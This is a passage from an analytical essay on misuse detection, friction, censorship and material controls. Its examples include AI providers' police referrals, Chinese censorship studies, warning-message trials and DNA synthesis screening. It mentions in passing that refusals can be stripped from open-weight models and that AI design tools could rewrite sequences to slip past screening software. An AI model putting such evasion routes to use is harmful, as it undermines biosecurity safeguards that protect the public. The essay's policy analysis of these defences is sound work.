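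Even after the review, honest users outnumber malicious ones by ten to one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what the provider does next. Asking all 110 people a few more questions seems reasonable, but sending the police to their homes would be hard to defend. If others learned that a provider had done so, many of them might avoid asking lawful questions.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of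 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many flagged accounts the staff reviewed or how many of the referrals concerned a real threat.

A provider can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to hackers, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In the example above, if the provider acted only on users whom the detector had flagged on two separate occasions, and the errors were independent, only about 10 honest users would remain alongside the 10 malicious ones. But waiting delays the response. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a virologist whose ordinary questions set off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again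 on Tuesday.

### How friction helps detection

Friction lengthens the time to harm, as the safeguards did in the earlier worked example, and this makes the timing condition easier to meet. This is true even for people who never give up.

Friction can also force people to expose themselves more often. Say that each attempt to get past a safeguard carries an independent 5% chance that someone notices. The chance that someone has noticed after n attempts is

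1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting a misuser at least once is 40% after 10 attempts, 72% after 25 and 92% after 50. A detector that misses most individual attempts can therefore still catch most misusers if the safeguards are hard enough to get past that they have to try many times.

People who fear detection also take on extra work to avoid it. Bleek reports that Aum's members decided against ordering their bacteria from legitimate culture collections, presumably because the police could have traced the order. Instead, they dug up soil that they hoped contained the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. The project most likely failed because they never obtained or isolated the bacterium. If so, the possibility of a traceable order did more to stop the project than the police did, although the cult made so many other mistakes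 that it might have failed even with the right bacterium.

The 92% figure depends heavily on each attempt having an independent chance of being noticed. A detector might instead recognise certain wordings every time and miss all others. If 5% of misusers use a wording it recognises, its average chance of noticing an attempt is still 5%. But it never notices the other 95%, so the chance of noticing a given misuser stays at 5% whether that person makes 50 attempts or 5,000. Tests that report only the average rate per attempt would give the same result for this detector and the one in the formula.

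Skilled attackers look for such blind spots. Kutscher describes spies who deliberately break into routers and similar equipment, which usually can't run intrusion-detection software. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. Making more attempts won't expose attackers who have found a gap like this, so a defender has to add a different kind of detector or check some activity at random. If staff at an AI provider read a random 1% of conversations and could recognise misuse when they saw it, someone who misused the AI in 50 conversations would have about a 39% chance of being caught, however they worded their requests. But reading 1% of everyone's conversations would take an enormous amount of work and seriously intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

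Repeated requests also make honest users more likely to be flagged. If the 0.1% false alarm rate in the earlier example applied independently to each request, and each of the 10 million users made 50 requests, the detector would wrongly flag almost 5% of them, or about 490,000 people. Friction that makes honest users rephrase and retry would raise that number. Friction therefore helps detection most when it falls mainly on misusers, or when the detector looks for patterns that honest users don't produce by retrying.

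### What has to follow an alarm

Detection is of little use without records, a way to connect them to a person, and somebody with the power to act. Records are the simplest of these, but they often don't go back far enough. Kutscher notes that many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so when they discover an intruder who arrived a year earlier, they can't find out how the intruder got in or learn everything that was taken. AI companies must also decide how long to keep conversations.

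Police can know what is happening and still lack the legal power to act. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the Japanese police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

A recent case in Canada shows that early detection can fail to prevent an attack. In February 2026, according to the police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before committing suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that staff had reviewed and banned the account but had not told the police because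 they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the suspect's name, the company discovered that the suspect had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

Eight months would have been ample time to respond. The detector worked, but OpenAI only banned the account, which had little consequence for the user and didn't alert anyone who could visit the house. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a date to be referred to the police, and that it would refer the same account today. The looser criteria should catch more real threats, but they will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Whether the June decision was a bad one depends partly on how many other accounts looked equally alarming but were not followed by violence.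 Nobody can be sure that a police visit would have prevented the attack.

The law on such reports is unsettled. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company should have warned the police. No court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company, and all of the claims are untested (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, which should speed up voluntary referrals but doesn't settle when the company is legally required to make one.

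Companies have a much better established process for reporting child sexual abuse material. In the United States, they send reports to a clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which OpenAI says reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, hundreds of times the rate of its referrals for violence, although several reports can concern the same user. Reviewers can often recognise the offence on sight because the images are themselves illegal, whereas with a violent conversation they have to guess what the user will do.

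## What happens when information is made harder to reach or its readers are watched?

Political scientists and economists have since tested Scott Alexander's guess that a filter can keep most Chinese readers away from foreign websites even when it is easy to get around. Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018), the fullest account, argues that censorship in China works more like a tax than a ban. Reaching the information takes extra time, money and attention, and most people decide it isn't worth it.

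### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts divides censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening people with punishment for what they say. The main example of friction, as defined earlier, is China's Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign sites for anyone without a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer abroad. Flooding means burying information under distractions. Roberts (2017) estimated in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that Chinese government workers write about 448 million distracting posts a year, mostly around crises.

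Fear depends on detection, and the government directs it mainly at journalists, activists and others with large followings. Ordinary people mostly encounter friction and flooding, often without noticing them.

*Censored* reports a 2015 survey of urban residents, 60% of whom had used the internet. Only 52% of those users knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Of everyone surveyed, 5% had ever bypassed it, or about one in six of those who knew they could. The rest mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid, although frightened people may not admit it in a survey.

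Online behaviour is consistent with the survey. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) uses location-tagged posts to estimate what share of internet users tweeted on a typical day in 2014. The estimate was 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available, and 0.026% in mainland China, where the government had blocked it since 2009. The comparison is crude because the two places differ in more than censorship, but it is hard to attribute a 65-fold gap to users' preferences.

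Weekend staffing provides better evidence of whether censorship reduces discussion. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer, and *Censored* finds that people discuss sensitive events for longer when they happen at a weekend. People may also have more time to talk then, but the timing of unexpected scandals doesn't depend on moderators' shifts.

### Removing the friction changed little by itself

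Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether China's firewall was the only thing keeping people from foreign news by giving some students at two Beijing universities a way past it. They recruited 1,807 students, set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship, and randomly assigned the other 1,476. About two-thirds of those assigned received 18 months' free use of a fast tool that took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month.

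Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it. By contrast, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week. Among those who used the tool actively, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged 650 of the students with access to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about foreign news sites, with little effect. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. Reading time rose to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the tool, and stayed higher after the payments stopped. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, the encouraged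 students spent about nine minutes on the site, compared with two for those given access alone.

When the free subscriptions ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep theirs. Nearly 21% of the students given access without encouragement also intended to renew. These students hardly read foreign news, so part of the attraction was probably Google, social media and entertainment.

The students had ignored foreign news partly because they underestimated its value, and years of censorship had given them little chance to learn it. The effect of friction can therefore outlast the obstacle, but it is also fragile. Chen and Yang calculated that if every student received the same access and encouragement, enough would read the news and talk about it to inform the whole student population. However, these were elite students, and Chen and Yang assumed that the government would not react.

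### A sudden block can backfire

On 29 September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests, the Chinese government blocked Instagram without warning. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 location-tagged Instagram posts from the mainland. In their sample, the average number of users posting each day fell by about 47% after the block, from 6,368 to 3,376. Those still posting must have been using a VPN or something similar.

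Many people had only just acquired a VPN. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts in the sample increased by more than 600% that day. Views also rose sharply for Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had long blocked, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

Nearly 80% of the first accounts that the new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. These users had not joined for politics, but by their second day on the site they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*: people who learn to evade a block to keep something they enjoy can then reach everything else it blocks.

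The evidence that the block, rather than the protests, caused the change is fairly strong. The protests had begun three days earlier without producing a surge in Twitter use, and use in Hong Kong itself did not jump on the day of the block. However, location tags cover only a small and unrepresentative share of users.

The block still worked on Instagram, which lost nearly half its daily posters in the sample, but it backfired by increasing access to other blocked material. Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire this way when it is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they lose, and when they are unlikely to suffer for evading it. By contrast, the Chinese government had slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely.

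A block can also make people curious about the blocked material, which is known as the *Streisand effect*. In one experiment in *Censored*, people who saw a simulated block page when they tried to read an article were more likely to keep looking for information on its subject. In another, after censors removed their posts, social media users were more likely to keep posting about the same topic than similar users whose posts stayed up. Visible censorship also often frightens people, as Roberts acknowledged to Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, so a government has to guess which reaction will be stronger.

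### Warnings at the point of access

A warning message is a much weaker obstacle than a firewall, because anyone can click past it. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings with a *honeypot*, a fake site used as bait. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website, advertised it to young Australian men, and placed advertisements on it for a fictitious pornography site whose models were supposedly just over the legal age. The pornography site was a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material.

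The 419 people who clicked on the advertisement either went straight to the fake site's entrance or first saw one of four warnings. Of those who saw no warning, 27% turned back. That rose to about 49% among people warned that police could obtain IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) to track users, and 52% among those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. Warnings about psychological harm to viewers or to the women shown had smaller effects.

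Two later trials used the same kind of trap. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography to men in exchange for uploading a sexual image of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* again used "barely legal" pornography as the bait and compared threats with offers of help.

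| What the fake site offered | People in the trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Pornography in exchange for a sexual image | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| "Barely legal" pornography, later trial | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47% |

This is good evidence that a brief interruption can change behaviour, because people were assigned to groups at random and didn't know they were being studied. It is less clear why the warnings worked. Fear of the police can't be the whole reason, because offers of help also turned people back. Some of the effect may be friction, since every warning added a page to click through and no group was shown a blank page for comparison.

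The trials also recorded only one decision on one site, so they could not show whether a man who turned back searched elsewhere a minute later. Everyone in them had arrived by clicking on an advertisement, which is a highly impulsive form of misuse.

A larger test took place on a real site, Pornhub. From February 2021, the site showed a warning to users in the United Kingdom whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that offered information about a confidential support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings and a statistically significant decline in such searches over the period. According to NWG Network, a single warning was enough to stop these searches in 82% of sessions.

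The decline is encouraging but doesn't show how much effect the warnings had, because the evaluators had no data from before the warnings began. The 82% is also uncertain because the evaluators identified sessions by a tracking cookie, so a person who cleared their cookies and searched again would be counted as someone new. Users could also have moved to another site or learned words that did not trigger the warning.

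Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information, roughly one for every 1,700 appearances. The evaluators judged that it had probably led to about 68 calls or chats to the support service. In their slides, *reThink Chatbot*, they report that the effect diminished over time and suggest changing the warning page to keep people's attention. Even so, showing a message costs almost nothing, and 68 conversations with people worried about their own behaviour could be well worth having.

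### Readers who think they are being watched

A warning that the police can trace visitors may stop someone from committing a crime. It may also stop people from reading things they have a right to read, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the best-known attempt to measure one, used the disclosures of Edward Snowden. Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in June 2013 how widely the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet.

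Penney found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures, according to The Washington Times (2016). *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, adds that traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

To separate a sudden change from an existing trend, Penney used an *interrupted time series*. In its simplest form, this method fits monthly views to

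views = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − t₀)

where t is the month, t₀ is the month of the disclosures, and A is 0 before them and 1 afterwards. The slope b describes the trend before the break, c the immediate jump or fall, and d the change in slope. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), in a review of the study, reports an immediate fall of more than 30%. Penney also ran the analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic, to check that the site as a whole had not simply lost readers.

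The method can locate a break but can't prove what caused it. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and falling by June, which would exaggerate the drop. The Signpost also notes that combined counts of mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015, so some readers may have switched to phones rather than stopped reading. However, that would more naturally produce a gradual decline than a sudden one.

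It is also uncertain how long a chilling effect lasts. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions earlier work in which Google searches for terms that might look suspicious fell, but the drop faded after a few months. People also don't always mind a record of what they read. Chen and Yang told their students that the tool logged their browsing under an anonymous number, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to look at pornography. Those students had little reason to expect consequences, whereas a reader who looks up car bombs may worry that an intelligence agency will misjudge their intentions.

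If Penney's result is roughly right, monitoring also deters honest readers, an effect that the earlier inequality, G > C + p × L, leaves out. These readers don't know how accurate the detector is and may stay away to be safe. Page counts don't identify who stopped reading, but since hardly anyone who looks up the Taliban is planning an attack, nearly all the lost readers must have been students, journalists and other curious people.

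### What carries over to dangerous technical information

None of these studies followed anyone who was trying to build a weapon. Most of their subjects were curious, bored or acting on impulse, like the people in Alexander's examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about the few committed people behind a planned attack, and the most persistent of them may hardly notice such obstacles.

Political censorship and controls on weapons information also have different aims. An authoritarian government can tolerate a few million people reading foreign newspapers, because political news usually needs a large audience before it can threaten a government. Instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous when only one person reads them.

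The people who get past a restriction are also unlikely to be a random sample. Roberts found that those who evaded the firewall tended to be richer and better educated, and describes the firewall as a regressive tax. Someone with the money and skill to get around a restriction on technical information would probably also be better able to use that information.

Other findings apply better to dangerous information. Many people who could have bypassed the firewall didn't know it was there or saw no reason to try, so friction should work best on dangerous information that few people know exists. Publicity can undo this. An official who condemns a particular paper by name may prompt people to look for it, as Chen and Yang's quizzes prompted people to read the *New York Times*.

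The Instagram case suggests that it is risky to take away a tool people already depend on. A biologist who suddenly loses access to a database they need every day has a strong reason to learn a workaround, which may also give them access to other restricted material. Arranging approved access for legitimate users before the restriction begins would remove much of that incentive. The studies don't show how many biologists would look for a workaround without approved access.

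Warnings are probably worth using where misuse is impulsive, such as when a teenager wonders for an evening about making an explosive, but a committed attacker learns nothing new from them.

### The same tools serve repression

Roberts's evidence that friction works is also evidence that it helps an authoritarian government stay in power. The few people who get past the firewall are easier to watch, and *Censored* points out that this leaves them more exposed to threats and harassment. Safeguards help a defender notice misuse by the same mechanism, but here it exposes people who want to read the news. The firewall also separates these sceptical readers from the wider public they would need to reach to have much political influence.

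A democratic government that builds a system to find people reading about nerve agents could later use it to find people reading about strikes or abortion. Civil libertarians object that good intentions at the start don't constrain whoever runs the system next. Defenders of monitoring can answer that some information is dangerous enough to justify it, but that argument only supports watching a short list of topics, not keeping records of everyone's reading.

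In 2013 a coalition of surveillance critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International, published principles for communications surveillance. The principles call for a clear law, proof that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, approval by an independent judicial authority, and public oversight. They also say authorities should tell people that they have been under surveillance, but may wait if telling them would endanger an investigation. The principles mainly address governments, so they leave open what a company owes its users when it reads their conversations under its own terms of service.

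Openness can make friction less effective. Roberts argues that friction provokes little protest in China because so few people notice it, and a government that announces each restriction invites both protest and curiosity. But in the warning trials, messages that stated the reason for an obstacle turned people away, which suggests that openness does not always weaken friction. Its effect probably depends on whether people accept the reason. Roberts reports that Chinese citizens largely support rules against pornography and spam but oppose censorship that infringes on individual freedoms. A restriction on pathogen research may still work when explained publicly if most people who encounter it consider it sensible, but nobody has run the equivalent trial with biologists.

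## Can the materials be watched instead of the information?

A government worried about homemade bombs could watch who buys the ingredients instead of tracking who reads about bombs, which could frighten off honest readers. Instructions are so easy to copy that a single leak can make them permanently available to everyone, whereas ingredients get used up and have to be replaced, which gives sellers a chance to question buyers at every purchase. Buying ingredients is also better evidence of intent than reading, because far more people are curious about explosives than want to make any.

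Watching materials only works if misusers need them. It works best when few firms sell them and honest buyers are easy to recognise.

### Ingredients for explosives

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, controls chemicals that people can turn into explosives. It bars members of the public from buying or possessing *restricted* chemicals above a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide, which hairdressers use as bleach, the limit is 12%. A member state may license people to buy stronger solutions of some restricted chemicals after considering why they want them, how they will store them and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses and farmers can buy without a licence, but the seller must record their identity, their trade and how they intend to use the product.

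Anyone may buy *reportable* chemicals such as acetone, which is in nail varnish remover. But sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions involving restricted or reportable chemicals to a national contact point within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if the buyer can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The regulation therefore prevents the public from buying restricted chemicals, adds friction when professionals buy them, and helps detect suspicious purchases by anyone.

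Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Before Anders Breivik bombed Oslo in July 2011, Norwegian customs had given the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemicals dealer, and Breivik's name was on it. The Gjørv Commission (2012), the official inquiry, concluded that the service could have discovered him before the attack if it had worked better.

Bombings are too rare to show how many attacks the EU's rules prevent. Goods that people misuse every day provide better evidence.

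### Cold medicine and painkillers

Illegal laboratories in the United States have long made methamphetamine from ingredients in cold medicines. In 1995 the federal government shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of these ingredients nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half.

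The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that violent or property crime fell substantially at any point.

Since 2006, federal law has also required US retailers to keep medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check buyers' identity and log each sale. Many states linked these logs electronically, so a pharmacy can refuse a buyer who has reached the legal limit elsewhere. The US Government Accountability Office (2013), in *Drug Control*, reported that this tracking blocked excess purchases and gave the police leads, but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories they found. Producers had got around the limits by recruiting groups of people who each bought a legal amount. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are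 Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, found that state restrictions on these medicines cut the number of laboratories by about 36% but did not detectably reduce methamphetamine use, presumably because traffickers could supply the drug from elsewhere.

Methamphetamine is a hard test for this kind of control because its producers have paying customers and a strong incentive to find new suppliers. Someone planning a single attack has no such trade to rely on, but may need to buy the material only once, so a month-long lapse in the control could be enough for them to get it.

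Britain's limit on paracetamol, a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose, was a much milder rule. Since September 1998, pharmacies have normally sold packs of no more than 32 tablets, and other shops packs of no more than 16. A customer can still buy more at a second shop. *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol* (Hawton and colleagues, 2013) compared deaths in England and Wales before and after the change. It estimated 17 fewer suicides and deaths of undetermined intent per quarter, a fall of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over about 11 years.

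Researchers dispute whether the smaller packs caused the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol Poisoning*, found that deaths from other drugs fell over the same period, so the decline could have been part of a wider trend. Hawton and colleagues allowed for deaths from other poisons and for suicides overall, and their estimate hardly changed. Their evidence on liver damage was less consistent. Registrations for transplants fell by 61%, but transplants did not clearly fall, and a more cautious analysis found no reduction in registrations. The smaller packs probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765. As with the change in household gas, the result is little evidence of how such a measure would affect someone who plans for months.

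### DNA made to order

Synthetic DNA is the material that biosecurity specialists most want to watch. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence, written as a string of letters that represent bases, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002 researchers used synthetic DNA to build poliovirus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that demonstration in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

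*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues in detail for treating DNA as a chokepoint. Its authors have a stake in the answer because they work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a special breed of laboratory mouse would only push an attacker towards a pathogen that didn't need it. A supplier can also learn more from an order for DNA than from one for pipettes, because it can examine the sequence as well as the buyer. Long, accurate DNA is hard to make, so only about 200 companies sell it, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

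The UK government was less alarmed, judging in a policy paper that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". IFP itself acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

### What a supplier checks

Screening has two parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer, for instance by looking at their employer, publications and sanctions lists. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier finds out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it before shipping, and may refuse the order or report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes US health department guidance that also recommends recording every transfer of such DNA, so that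 a laboratory can't pass it on unnoticed.

The sequence check is cheap, and free tools exist for it. Checking customers costs more because staff often have to follow up by hand. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so at $1.18 the check adds little friction for an honest buyer.

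Many of the large suppliers already screen voluntarily. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. In the protocol's 2017 version, the consortium said its members had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

That figure is less reassuring than it appears, because a buyer with bad intentions can seek out a company that never checks, and even one with little capacity could be enough. Some companies that claim to screen do it badly. According to IFP, several studies in which testers placed trial orders found that screening across the industry would not stop a determined person. Most of those studies are unpublished, to avoid revealing specific weaknesses, and critics disputed the methods of a public one from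 2025, so outsiders can't easily judge how large the problem is.

Companies have little financial reason to improve their screening. A supplier that screens pays for it and may lose customers to one that doesn't, while everyone benefits.

### How many suppliers have to screen?

Sentinel Bio worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to model a person who tries one supplier after another. A simplified version shows how coverage affects the result. Suppose the person picks suppliers at random, a share c of them screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. After each refusal, the person tries again with probability r, and otherwise gives up or is in police custody. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is

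(1 − c × e) / (1 − r × c × e)

The table uses made-up values, with screening that catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance of success if half of refusals end the attempt | Chance of success if one refusal in ten ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Screening achieves little when few suppliers do it, because a refused buyer goes to another supplier. IFP reports the same pattern from the full model. Going from 10% to 20% coverage hardly matters, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50% or 60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is more than 80%. The last column shows that even universal screening fails about half the time if a refusal rarely leads to an investigation, since the buyer can keep trying until a check misses something.

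The formula also assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. A buyer who can find a supplier that doesn't screen will succeed at any level of coverage below 100%. IFP therefore wants to keep buyers uncertain, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped US police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

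The comparison with LoJack overstates how well screening works, as IFP's own finding that 20% coverage achieves almost nothing suggests. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a person planning an attack can stop after one successful order. LoJack also led the police to the thief, while a refused DNA order may not lead to an investigation unless the supplier reports it.

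### The law at the end of 2026

The United States has moved furthest towards compulsory screening, but only for some buyers. In 2024 the government began requiring recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened, but it relied on suppliers' own statements that they did. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that under the new rules, suppliers to federally funded researchers must check every order of 50 or more bases with software that a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has verified. These suppliers also have to confirm who their customers are, tell federal authorities about any order the software flags and keep records for at least eight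 years. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

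Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money remain outside the policy. Many will still be screened because their supplier also serves universities, but a supplier with only private customers can ignore the rules. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would close this gap. It would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, leaders of US companies that make DNA joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November, when NTI urged it to combine the bills pending in the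 two chambers.

One feature of the new policy conflicts with IFP's advice. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest laboratories need this list to comply, but it also helps others guess which suppliers don't screen. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this problem within the United States.

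Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. By August 2026 ministers were considering changing the law to make suppliers check customers and report worrying orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that mandatory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for each £1 spent. That estimate must depend on a guess about how often an attack would otherwise happen, since there are no past attacks of this kind to count.

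The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, although most of the package is meant to reduce regulation. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, a condition on EU research funding and a binding EU-wide rule. The funding condition resembles the US policy and would presumably leave a similar gap for private buyers.

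National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies everywhere may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This incentive is weaker for a company that sells only at home, and China has more suppliers than any other country. Some leading Chinese companies do screen, but a would-be attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

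### Ways round the supplier

Screening orders at companies that sell DNA by post doesn't cover *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Carter points out in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that the existing system relies on central suppliers who see each order. The new US policy requires covered machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use, but it applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that machines already in laboratories could still be misused, since the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. Few benchtop synthesisers exist so far and they can't yet match the large suppliers, so manufacturers still have time to build in controls before the machines spread.

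Short pieces of DNA are another weakness. They are harder to recognise as part of something dangerous, up to five times as many companies make them, and no single supplier can see what a customer has ordered from the others. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this concern about the US policy. Some tools can screen pieces shorter than the policy covers, and several groups have begun work on a clearing house where suppliers could compare orders. Sharing orders would expose companies' confidential research to more people, so the clearing house would need strong protection.

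An attacker might also avoid synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that researchers can alter existing DNA without making it from scratch, and IFP considers live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as synthetic DNA. DNA screening therefore has to work alongside controls on the laboratories and collections that hold dangerous organisms.

### Does it matter whether AI models are open or closed?

Someone who gets advice from an open-weight model needs the same DNA as someone who uses a hosted one, and the supplier checks both orders the same way. Users can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, but that doesn't affect the supplier's software. A supplier can also flag an order months before any harm occurs, which makes the timing condition easier to meet. This is a strong argument for screening DNA orders whatever governments decide about AI models.

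Advances in AI could weaken this control, however. IFP describes a study in *Science* which found that protein design tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software, and in laboratory tests a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. IFP therefore considers this less urgent than the problem of suppliers who don't screen at all, but expects better AI to shrink the safety margin. If a design tool that can defeat screening is open, nobody can withdraw it while developers update the screening. AI that teaches laboratory skills could also make it easier to bypass suppliers, which would weaken the control even if screening caught every dangerous sequence.

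The provider of a hosted model might also notice a plot from a worrying series of questions, long before anyone orders DNA. Sentinel Bio is supporting a system that would let researchers use one credential with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. If the person uses an open-weight model at home, the DNA order may be the first sign that anyone else can see, which makes screening DNA orders more important and a mistake in it more serious.

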